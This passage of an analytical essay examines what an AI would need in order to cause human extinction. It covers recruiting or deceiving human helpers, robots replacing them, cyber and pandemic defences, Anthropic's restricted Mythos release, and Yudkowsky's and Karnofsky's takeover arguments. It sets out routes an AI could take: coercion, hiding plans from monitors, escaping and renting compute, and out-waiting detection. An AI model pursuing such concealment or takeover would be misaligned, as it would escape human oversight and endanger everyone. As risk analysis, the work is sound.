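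Coercion is harder for an AI without a body. Bleek recounts that in 1989 Aum killed a member who tried to leave. An AI would need a person or a machine to carry out a threat of violence, but it could still threaten to reveal someone's secrets.

### Whose aim it is

A willing helper might have their own plan and use the AI as an assistant, rather than being recruited by it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts events in which AI helps to kill all or almost all humans into five kinds, according to who intends the killing: a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, the AI itself, or nobody.

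A less capable AI may be enough to cause human extinction if people supply the intent. The AI doesn't have to develop a goal of its own or hide that goal from its developer, and people can do the planning and physical work that it is bad at. An AI that couldn't cause extinction by itself could still provide the one thing a determined group lacks.

An obvious objection is that hardly anyone wants everyone dead. Even Aum's members expected to survive. Critch and Tsimerman mention the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, but that movement wants people to choose extinction. They also imagine a future in which people compete to commit atrocities in simulated worlds and some come to want to commit real ones, which is possible but speculative.

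Their stories about states and institutions don't require anyone to want extinction, because an intent to kill some people is enough, even if the killing then spreads to almost everyone. In one story, governments program fleets of drones to retaliate when a rival crosses a line, and small clashes escalate into a global war. In another, a robotics company at war with governments releases a disease after vaccinating its own staff. Many more people would take part in plans like these than in a plan to kill everyone, since soldiers and employees have often helped to kill outsiders.

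But neither story ends in extinction as defined here. "Almost all" humans die in the war and "most" in the epidemic, and the vaccinated staff are among the most likely to survive. People who kill for an advantage want to live to enjoy it, so they try to protect themselves and those close to them. Human intent therefore makes it much easier for a weak AI to contribute to mass killing than to extinction.

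### How many people can keep a secret

Plots with many members also tend to leak. If each of *n* people who know enough to expose a plot has a chance *ℓ* of doing so, and they act independently, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − ℓ)ⁿ.

If *ℓ* is 1%, the probability that everyone keeps the secret is about 89% for a dozen people and about 0.004% for a thousand. Aum had thousands of members but kept the number of insiders near a dozen. An AI could also try to keep *n* small by deceiving most of its helpers.

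A leak protects people only if somebody acts on it. Neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of Aum's buildings, and police took samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack. Danzig's team called the police's pursuit of the group "remarkably lax". Even so, the pursuit repeatedly disrupted the weapons programmes. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the group, fearing a raid, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police hadn't known existed.

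The argument from leaks does not apply to Critch and Tsimerman's case of extinction without intent, because there would be no secret to reveal. In that case, companies and governments hand work and then political power to machines, the machine economy takes over farmland, and most of the remaining people starve. The people who helped would be ordinary workers, investors and voters.

### When machines replace helpers

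Machines reduce the number of people who could expose a plan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan requires the work of 10,000 people, each of whom would know enough to expose it and has a 0.1% chance of doing so.

| Share of the work done by machines | People still needed | Chance that nobody exposes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99% | 100 | 90% |
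| 99.9% | 10 | 99% |

Automating 90% of the work raises the chance that the plan stays secret from almost nothing to more than a third, although the plan would still fail without the remaining thousand people. Robots could therefore make an AI much more dangerous long before they could replace everyone. The table leaves out the machines' owners, who might notice what the machines were doing, and the people the AI would have to deceive or hack to get control of the machines.

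Critch and Tsimerman's stories include this kind of substitution. Drones replace soldiers, and then AI systems replace the people who commanded the drones remotely. In the story about the robotics company, robots build and operate the laboratory equipment, which helps the company avoid detection. A human technician might have refused the work or told someone about it. Most such work still needs a person today because humanoid robots are rare and clumsy, though their numbers are growing fast.

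Developers can train AI systems to refuse harmful orders, and a drone that refused to fire on a city would protect the people there as a soldier's refusal would. But soldiers decide individually, so some may refuse even if most obey, while drones that run the same software will probably all obey or all refuse. Anyone who can change that software, including an AI, would therefore have to overcome the refusal only once, not separately for each drone.

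## Defences and the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A given AI would be more dangerous in a world with more robots, laboratories or helpers, and less dangerous in one with better defences. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at attacking software to release to the public. It gave access to organisations that repair important software, so that they could fix the likely targets before similar models became common.

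Someone who broke into the software of every bank and power company could do terrible harm and still be a long way from killing everyone. The case matters here because Anthropic and its partners tried to reduce the danger by changing the software the model could attack, without changing the model itself. In the notation of the extinction threshold, they changed *w* and kept *a* the same.

### Who got the model and what they fixed

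The programme, described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), began on 7 April with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

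By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. In June, Anthropic added to the project about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them, especially in open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched.

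The table compares the counts for flaws of all severities that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November with those that Openwall (2026), a software security project, copied from the same page in May.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
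| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Although the share of flaws patched doubled, the number still open tripled. At the average pace of those months, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if nobody reported another flaw. The real backlog may be somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and some of the 3,225 reports Anthropic sent without an independent check may be false alarms. However, users remain exposed to a patched flaw until they install the patch.

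In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The security company VulnCheck calculated that only 0.8% of the findings had been fixed after five months. That percentage is a little unfair, since many of the findings were candidates that nobody had yet checked. But the critics are right that finding many flaws doesn't mean that software has become much safer.

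Fixing half the flaws in a system may also remove much less than half the danger. Suppose a network has 20 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and an AI has a 20% chance of finding each. If the chances are independent, it finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. After defenders fix ten of the flaws, the probability is still 89%. With only two left, it is 36%. Most of the benefit of patching comes from the last few fixes, so defenders who stop early miss much of it.

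Companies that fix their own code can move faster than volunteers. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The open-source backlog therefore overstates how slowly flaws are fixed in software as a whole, though much other software is built on open-source code.

### What Anthropic released later

Anthropic never planned to make Mythos Preview generally available. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class that blocked cybersecurity work that could be used for attack or defence. An Anthropic manager told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might block some legitimate security work.

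Anthropic released a stronger version, Mythos 5, only to vetted partners. The US government then ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later let it restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. In August the company put Mythos 5 into a tool that scans a customer's own code (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't instruct the model directly. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

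The newest version in the series is still available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Two customers may therefore be able to do very different things with the same model.

### The 32-step network test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried Mythos Preview on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 computers and has to take over the whole network, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed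 22 steps on average.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a rise from three to six could easily be chance. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because the earlier one had never completed it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the partners in Project Glasswing received a much stronger version than the one in some early tests. This partly explains why people disagreed about how good Mythos Preview was.

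The simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, and the May results don't show this either.

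A later test of a stronger model suggests that defences still matter. The security company Irregular found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. The model's danger depended on how well the target was hardened, which the target's owner has some control over. The result doesn't show that hardened systems will withstand the next model.

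### How long defenders have

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, proposed the idea of an *adaptation buffer* in 2025. The buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, during which people can improve their defences. The first company to reach a capability usually spends a lot, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Toner therefore doubts that governments can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading for long, and thinks they should use the delay to prepare.

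*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues (2024), sorts the preparations into three kinds. People can *avoid* harm by making a dangerous use of AI less likely or harder to attempt, *defend* against it by stopping an attempt from doing damage, and *remedy* it by limiting how far the damage spreads. With software, checking who may use a model helps avoid an attack, patching defends against one, and backups help a company recover. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent, which is close to lowering P(a, w) by changing *w* while *a* stays fixed.

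One estimate of the buffer's length is the time by which *open-weight* models trail closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. In May, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated for Epoch AI that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones in general capability by an average of four months since January 2026. For cyber tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a gap of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

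If AISI's estimate of four to seven months held for Mythos Preview, open models would match it between August and November 2026. But Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, and AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would catch up on the same schedule. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. By 2 November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

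Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, seems to be better at some cyberattack tasks than others. It completed a simulated network attack, TechInformed reported. But in 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best comparison models did so in 20 on average. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart CAISI judged it significantly less capable than the latest leading models. Its safeguards provided little protection, since it tried to carry out attacks when told to.

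A rival company can also shorten the buffer. According to Epoch AI's table of models, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step test in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI could at least monitor its users and block some requests, which nobody can do once people run an open model on their own computers.

How useful the buffer is depends on how long the defences take to build. If a defence takes *D* months and the buffer lasts *B* months, people have to start at least

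D − B

months before the capability first appears. A patch that takes two weeks fits easily into a four-month buffer. The first COVID-19 vaccine took nearly eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, so with the same buffer someone would have needed a head start of about seven months. If improving the air in a country's buildings takes ten years, the head start is 116 months with a four-month buffer and 113 with a seven-month one. Delaying the spread of a model by a few months is valuable for software and nearly irrelevant for buildings.

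The buffer also protects people only from those who don't yet have the capability. If the first AI with a dangerous capability tried to use it on its own initiative, people would have no time to prepare after the capability appeared, however few customers had access.

### Defences against a pandemic

Disease comes closer to causing human extinction than a software attack does, and defences against it take longer to build. DNA screening and laboratory rules help prevent a biological attack. If they fail, people need to detect the disease, avoid catching it and stop it from reaching at least some communities.

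Early detection makes it harder for an attacker to act at scale before people respond. If infections double every three days, noticing the outbreak two weeks earlier means about 25 times fewer people have caught it. In 2022 British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage although nobody in the country had reported being paralysed by it. That is good evidence that sewage can give early warning of a known virus. A new virus is harder to spot because nobody knows what to test for, so a laboratory has to sequence the genetic material in the sample and recognise something dangerous in it.

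Respirators could stop the disease from infecting the people who keep water, food and electricity flowing. In laboratory tests, an N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of airborne particles, and some reusable models do better and last much longer. Unlike vaccines, filters work against a germ nobody has seen before. But trials of masks in everyday life have given mixed results, partly because many people wear them badly or not at all.

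Ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet lamps can clean indoor air without relying on people to wear masks. During a measles epidemic in 1941, Philadelphia schools with ultraviolet lamps had far fewer infections than schools without them. Later trials elsewhere were less encouraging, perhaps because children also infected one another outside the classroom. Clean air would help most where people spend long periods together.

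Partial protections can be enough in combination. Suppose each infected person would infect six others, clean air prevents 60% of those infections, and respirators prevent 60% of the rest. The number of new infections per case becomes

6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.96,

so the outbreak shrinks. Either measure alone would leave 2.4, and the outbreak would keep growing. The example assumes that the disease spreads through the air and that the two measures work equally well everywhere. A disease with another route of infection would need other defences, such as clean water or control of insects.

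To cause extinction, an attack must reach every human population, and isolation blocks that step. This is why RAND could not call disease a conclusive extinction threat. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa enforced a strict quarantine and had no influenza deaths. Nearby Western Samoa let in an infected ship and lost about a fifth of its people. A century later, New Zealand closed its border and kept COVID-19 deaths very low until most people had been vaccinated.

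*The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, 2020) compared 20 island nations as places from which people might rebuild after a pandemic. It ranked Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. All three have advantages such as distance, food or energy supplies, and enough people to maintain a technological society. But they import medicines, machinery and much else. Neither Samoa nor New Zealand had to manage without the rest of the world. A refuge would need stocks and skills to last until the disease died out or someone could make a vaccine.

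Island refuges differ from the other defences because they can prevent extinction without preventing a catastrophe. If a well-prepared island kept five million people alive while everyone else died, an AI trying to cause extinction would still have to overcome the island's defences. Someone who wants to protect the billions of people elsewhere would put detection, respirators and clean air first, while someone concerned only with extinction might spend more on refuges.

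### How prepared countries are

Countries were far from having all these defences in 2026. The United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) in January, which makes it harder for countries to share early warnings. The WHO's members had adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but decided that governments could not sign it until they had agreed on rules for sharing pathogen samples and the benefits of research on them.

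In 2023 ASHRAE, an American society of engineers, published a standard for reducing the spread of airborne infection in buildings. It is voluntary unless a government or other authority adopts it, and most existing buildings were designed without it. Natural refuges such as New Zealand still exist, but an island also needs a plan to close its border within days and live without imports for years.

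General scores of preparedness are not very reassuring either. The average country scored 38.9 out of 100 on the 2021 Global Health Security Index. The United States ranked first despite having suffered a very high death toll from COVID-19, so a high score doesn't show that a government will use its resources well. The index also covers ordinary outbreaks, which are much easier to survive than a disease designed to be as deadly as possible.

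### Decay, faster defence and planning around defences

Defences that exist today may not exist when people need them. The United States drew heavily on its stock of N95 respirators during the 2009 influenza pandemic, did not fully replace them, and ran short in 2020. New Zealand closed its quarantine hotels in 2022, once it no longer needed them for COVID-19. Software defences also decay, because programmers keep adding code with new flaws. The extinction threshold can therefore fall even if no AI improves and nobody builds more robots.

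AI could help people build and maintain defences faster. In a two-week project, AISI staff used leading models to look for mistakes in a test version of their own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Several of Anthropic's partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. If defenders get the best models first and can act on what the models find, better AI could make software safer overall, as Anthropic hopes.

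AI speeds up a defence less when most of the work is physical. Suppose a defence needs four months of design and 32 months of manufacturing and installation. An AI that did the design ten times as fast would shorten the project from 36 months to 32.4. Robots could speed up the rest, but the robots that install air filters might also do physical work for an AI that wanted to kill people. Whether more automation helped would depend on what people used it for and how well they protected it.

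An AI could also study the defences and plan around them, which an ordinary virus or earthquake cannot do. Having many refuges helps less if they share a weakness. Let *c* be the chance that an AI finds a weakness common to all of them, and *f* the chance that any one refuge fails for its own reasons otherwise. With *n* refuges, and independent failures apart from the common weakness, the chance that all fail is

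c + (1 − c)fⁿ.

If *c* is 5% and *f* is 30%, the chance is about 13.6% with two refuges and 5% with ten. Adding a hundred more would barely reduce the chance further. Making the refuges different, with separate supplies, communications and staff, could do more by lowering *c*. But *c* depends on the AI's skill as well as on the refuges, and an AI much better at planning than the refuges' designers might find a weakness they hadn't considered.

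## The claim that a superintelligence could make its own conditions

The best objection to the view that an AI's ability to cause extinction depends on the world around it is that an AI without robots, laboratories or helpers might be able to get them. People began with stone tools and now have robots and laboratories, and an AI much smarter than people might need far less time to make the same progress. If so, the state of the world would hold back only less capable AIs, because a superintelligence would build, buy or invent whatever it lacked.

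Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that an AI with high enough "cognitive powers" and some reasonable way of affecting the world "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". In his usual example, an AI with internet access buys ordinary services from commercial laboratories and gets an unsuspecting person to do a little manual work. The AI uses these to make microscopic machines that can build better ones. Later generations copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, so the AI no longer needs mines, power stations or people.

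The copying would make the starting world unimportant. Eric Drexler, whose 1992 book *Nanosystems* is the main source for these ideas, described tiny factories that could double in number every hour. At that rate, an AI that started with a hundred times as many factories as another would be less than seven hours ahead.

Yudkowsky calls his example a lower bound because he expects a superintelligence to think of something better. Scott Alexander illustrated the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten (2025) with a chimpanzee in a tree, which might feel safe from humans because it can't imagine ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. The analogy is a good reason not to trust anyone's list of what an AI could do. But a human arriving in the forest with nothing would take a long time to make a helicopter, and the chimpanzee's safety in the meantime would depend on what else was already available there.

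Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, no longer base their argument on molecular machines. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional AI called Sable starts with more ordinary methods. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable befriends isolated people, earns money as a remote freelancer, seeks access to biology laboratories through bribes and funding, and promotes robotics. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why did you pick this setup?*, an online supplement to the book, that they chose this route arbitrarily from many that lead to the same end. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

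### Whether the machines are possible

The longest defence of the molecular route is another supplement to the book, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. Its best evidence is algae, which are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double their population in less than a day. Each one contains ribosomes, which assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. Physics therefore permits tiny machines that copy themselves and build other things from instructions. Evolution produced them through small accidental changes, nearly all of which had to be useful immediately. Engineers can plan several changes at once, so they should be able to do better, just as aircraft can carry ten thousand times as much as any bird.

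*grey goo is unlikely*, an essay on self-copying machines that would outdo living cells, notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. A machine made largely of a rare material would have the same problem outside a factory. The essay also notes that large temperature differences can't persist at such a small scale, which rules out methods like melting a material and squirting it into place.

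*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines scientists' early attempts to work towards Drexler's machines. It describes a group that began work in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. The group wanted to place carbon atoms on a diamond surface, one pair at a time. In one of its simulations, the best tool failed to deposit the atoms four times out of five, though a later simulation was more encouraging.

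Only one team in the group did experiments. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, told titotal that they gave up on diamond after ten months with only a few poor microscope images. Without good images, they couldn't have told whether an atom had landed in the right place. They had more success with silicon, but Moriarty said that nobody had yet used this kind of tool to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. By titotal's guess, Drexler's nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if anyone ever builds them. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

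Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that human research was the wrong comparison. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could build such machines within a few years. He thought a self-copying diamond factory was probably possible in principle, but that if building one took the AIs ten years or more, they would probably have better ways to take over the world.

After *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* appeared on the forum LessWrong, readers argued about whether the failure of one example should count against the general claim. One reader imagined a woman who warns that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The reader thought she might still be right, but that her listeners should be a little less worried than before. Another reader answered that the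 warning was really about a saboteur on board, and that blowing up the boilers was only one way he might sink the ship.

The diamond experiments are only weak evidence against the general claim, since a superintelligence might use another material or make much faster progress. But Yudkowsky chose this example because people had analysed it in detail. If the route that looked best in theory was this hard in the laboratory, routes nobody has analysed may be hard too.

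Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a machine can be physically possible without the first smarter-than-human AIs being able to build it. In their supplement, they praise the physicist Richard Feynman, who calculated in 1959 that all the world's books would fit in a cube an eighth of a millimetre wide. Feynman was right about the direction of technology, but by the supplement's figures, a modern memory card still stores roughly 6,000 times less in the same volume. A correct calculation of what physics allows may therefore be of very little use in predicting when anyone will build it.

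### How much of the work is thinking

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could build such machines because the problem seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and testing need not take long. They defend this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, where they admit that fast thinkers must still wait for results.

As with building defences, faster thinking shortens only part of the work. Suppose a project would take people *H* years of thinking and *X* years of building, waiting and testing. If an AI thinks *s* times as fast and gets through the physical work *k* times as fast, it needs

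H/s + X/k

years. Take titotal's 60 years and suppose, for illustration, that 20 of them are thinking and 40 are physical work. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person, which would reduce the 20 years to less than a day. The 40 years would stay at 40 if *k* were 1 and fall to about five months if *k* were 100. People who disagree about how soon a superintelligence could build molecular machines mostly disagree about *k*.

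Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons to expect a high value. An AI could replace some tests with simulations, run many others at once, find answers in existing data, or design a device that works whichever of its guesses is true. They point out that a careful thinker could have accepted Einstein's theory of gravity before the 1919 solar eclipse provided new data to test it, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. They also mention the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because better methods and equipment sped up the last part of the work.

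Building a machine with thousands of parts is more like running the genome project than like choosing between two theories of gravity. The project sped up when people designed, made and installed new equipment. An AI might design better equipment, but somebody or something would have to make it. As titotal points out, the equations that govern atoms are too hard to solve exactly, and good approximations can take a supercomputer days or weeks. Someone also has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. An automated laboratory could do much of this, but an AI that had to build one first would face another large project.

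Yudkowsky has one impressive piece of evidence for a high *k*. He recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without enormous computers. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was not a superintelligence, then largely solved the problem for single proteins. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. It shows that an AI can reduce the need for new experiments when people have already done many of the relevant kind. An AI designing machines unlike anything in nature would have much less data to learn from.

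Cotra and Lee discussed this route briefly in their debate about self-sufficient AI. Lee thinks that enough smart AIs would probably "figure something out", but that it might take decades. Cotra thinks it is hard to show that superintelligent AI is very unlikely to invent such machines quickly, so a forecast based only on counting robots could be much too late. She is right, though nobody has good evidence that the probability is high either.

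### Winning by numbers

AIs might be able to defeat humanity without inventing anything extraordinary. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs no smarter than people could do it because there would be so many of them.

He assumes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person could do by working remotely from a computer. Training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could therefore pay for

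10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of work, or about 300 million years. The developer could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power, so there might soon be billions of them.

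The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs to run. Karnofsky's figure is about a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report, which he used as his source. With her central estimate and the same figure for training, he would have got about 30 million copies. But her central estimate for training is also higher, and he says that using her central figures throughout would make the population larger.

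Karnofsky also assumes that the copies all work together against people, and he defers explaining why. He thinks that having AIs spread across many companies and governments wouldn't help if those AIs sided with one another. If some sided with people instead, counting copies would greatly overstate the danger.

People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky thinks this would hinder the AIs but not stop them, because they could recruit people to rent property for them or hide what the servers were really doing. He expects that by then companies would have put AIs throughout the economy and given them control of many robots and weapons. If people instead made only a few AIs, the world would be full of unused computing power, which Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder". An escaped AI could rent some of it, run copies of itself and use their earnings to rent more.

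Karnofsky's argument therefore relies on things the AIs find in the world, especially computers, instead of exceptional skill. In 2000 the fastest supercomputer was too slow to run even one copy of such an AI at the speed he assumes. The AIs would also need people willing to deal with them and machines they could control. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or contain everyone, so his argument leads more directly to loss of control than to extinction, though loss of control might make extinction much easier to cause.

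### Building the robots first

AIs that had defeated humanity in the way Karnofsky describes might still depend on people for physical work. To kill everyone and keep running, they would have to replace those people first. If molecular machines are impossible and no AI ever becomes vastly smarter than people, an AI would need enough ordinary robots and factories to be self-sufficient in order to outlive us.

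These robots would be much harder to hide than Yudkowsky's microscopic, fast-multiplying machines. An AI could get the time and space it needed by taking control of a country, perhaps as its leader's secret adviser, and building the robots there. Even then, other countries might notice the construction and attack before the AI could survive without its power grid and a few large data centres. An optimistic estimate for the AI is that the work would take about a year, but that seems far too short for building chip factories, which would be the hardest part.

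If companies were already building the robots for profit, the AI wouldn't need to conquer a country or hide a factory. So the number of robots in the world matters more if molecular machines turn out to be impossible, because the AI would then have no quick way around a lack of robots.

### Conditions an AI finds and conditions it creates

An AI finds some conditions already in place, such as robots in a warehouse, and creates others, for example by paying a factory to make robots. Some conditions fall in between, because people were already creating them and the AI only made them happen sooner. Sable does this when it promotes robotics and laboratory automation.

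P(a, w) is the chance that the best plan open to an AI of capability *a* in world *w* causes extinction. It already covers all three, because the plan can include steps that change the world. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore compatible with the definition. It amounts to the claim that when *a* is high enough, P(a, w) is high whatever *w* is.

For a plan that begins with preparation, the probability is

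P(a, w) = R × S,

where *R* is the chance that the AI creates the conditions it needs before people stop it or time runs out, and *S* is the chance that it then succeeds. For the objection to work, *R* has to be close to 1 for a superintelligence almost wherever it starts. But creating conditions takes materials, time and concealment, and the starting world affects all of them.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI gets its first materials from existing laboratories willing to fill its orders. In 1950 no company made DNA to order, so an equally clever AI would have had to start from a much earlier step. Today it would find many suppliers, some of which screen orders. A superintelligence might get past the screening or find a method that didn't require DNA, but either would take some time or add some risk.

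A longer project is harder to conceal because people have more chances to notice it. The table uses the invented project, with 20 years of thinking and 40 years of physical work, and assumes the AI thinks 10,000 times as fast as people. The last two columns assume that people have a 20% or 50% chance each year of discovering and stopping the project.

| Speed-up of the physical work (*k*) | Time needed | Chance of finishing, 20% yearly risk | Chance of finishing, 50% yearly risk |
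|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 0.01% | Almost 0 |
| 10 | 4 years | 41% | 6% |
| 100 | 5 months | 91% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 15 days | 99% | 97% |

Better monitoring cuts the AI's chance of finishing from 41% to 6% when *k* is 10, but the same monitoring makes almost no difference when *k* is 1,000. So Yudkowsky could be right about a superintelligence even if monitoring works very well against a less capable AI.

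However, *k* also depends on the laboratories available to the AI. An AI that can send instructions to a thousand automated laboratories can run more experiments at once than an AI with one human helper at a bench. The spread of automated laboratories could therefore move the same AI down the table. A very smart AI might make up for a lack of laboratories by learning more from each experiment, but nobody knows how much more it could learn.

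### A ceiling on the threshold

There may be a level of capability above which the state of the world no longer matters. Take all the worlds that could plausibly exist when the AI starts, and suppose that more capability never lowers its chances. The ceiling is then

C = the highest value of T(w) in any of those worlds,

where T(w) is the extinction threshold in world *w*. An AI above C could cause extinction in any of these worlds, however few robots it found and however good the defences were.

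Whether a ceiling exists depends on which worlds count as plausible. An AI on a sealed computer that nobody ever looked at could not affect the world, however smart it was. Yudkowsky's claim excludes this case because it requires the AI to have some way of doing so. A ceiling is much more believable if the AI can use the internet and the world has laboratories and billions of people to talk to.

The first AI able to cause extinction could still be far below the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 90 on a scale of capability, and the threshold for causing extinction is 80 today but falls by 5 points a year as robots and automated laboratories spread. If the best AI is at 40 and gains 5 points a year, it reaches the threshold after four years, when both are at 60. It would have taken eight years if the world had stayed the same. The AI reaches the ceiling only after ten years, so people who watched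 only for a superintelligence at 90 would be six years late.

This example assumes steady progress. If an AI improved itself from 45 to 95 in a few weeks, it would pass the threshold and the ceiling at almost the same time, and the number of robots in the world would make no difference. Yudkowsky warns that AI may not improve at a pace that gives people time to react. He points to AlphaZero, which surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But AlphaZero could play vast numbers of games entirely on computers, and chemistry experiments are much slower than simulated games.

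People who think the state of the world won't matter therefore need evidence that AI can do unfamiliar physical engineering with very few experiments, not just evidence that molecular machines are possible. An AI that designed a new kind of molecular machine that worked on the first attempt would be a good start. They also need a reason to expect AI to jump from below the threshold to above the ceiling, since otherwise a weaker system would become dangerous first.

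People who doubt that there is a ceiling need to find an obstacle that more intelligence can't remove, such as a step that takes years however well the AI plans it, or a detection method it couldn't evade. Showing that one proposed machine wouldn't work is not enough, because an AI could try another. But someone can accept that a superintelligence would make its own conditions and still think the state of the world matters for the first dangerous AI. They only have to show that the threshold is far enough below the ceiling for AI to spend some time between the two.

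## Attempts to define the first AI able to kill everyone

If the first AI able to cause extinction could fall well short of superintelligence, people need a description other than "superintelligence" to recognise it by. *Minimum Viable Exterminator*, a LessWrong forum post from when GPT-4 was new, attempts to give one. Its title plays on "minimum viable product", a start-up term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing.

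According to the post, an AI able to kill everyone must be able to design a method of destroying humanity, carry it out in the world, and accept extermination as a lasting goal. The author thought an AI could meet all three conditions and still be worse than people at most things, just as a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. In the post's example, a fairly simple AI agent uses a specialised scientific model to design the method and persuades people online to do the physical work. The agent doesn't have to understand that it would also destroy itself.

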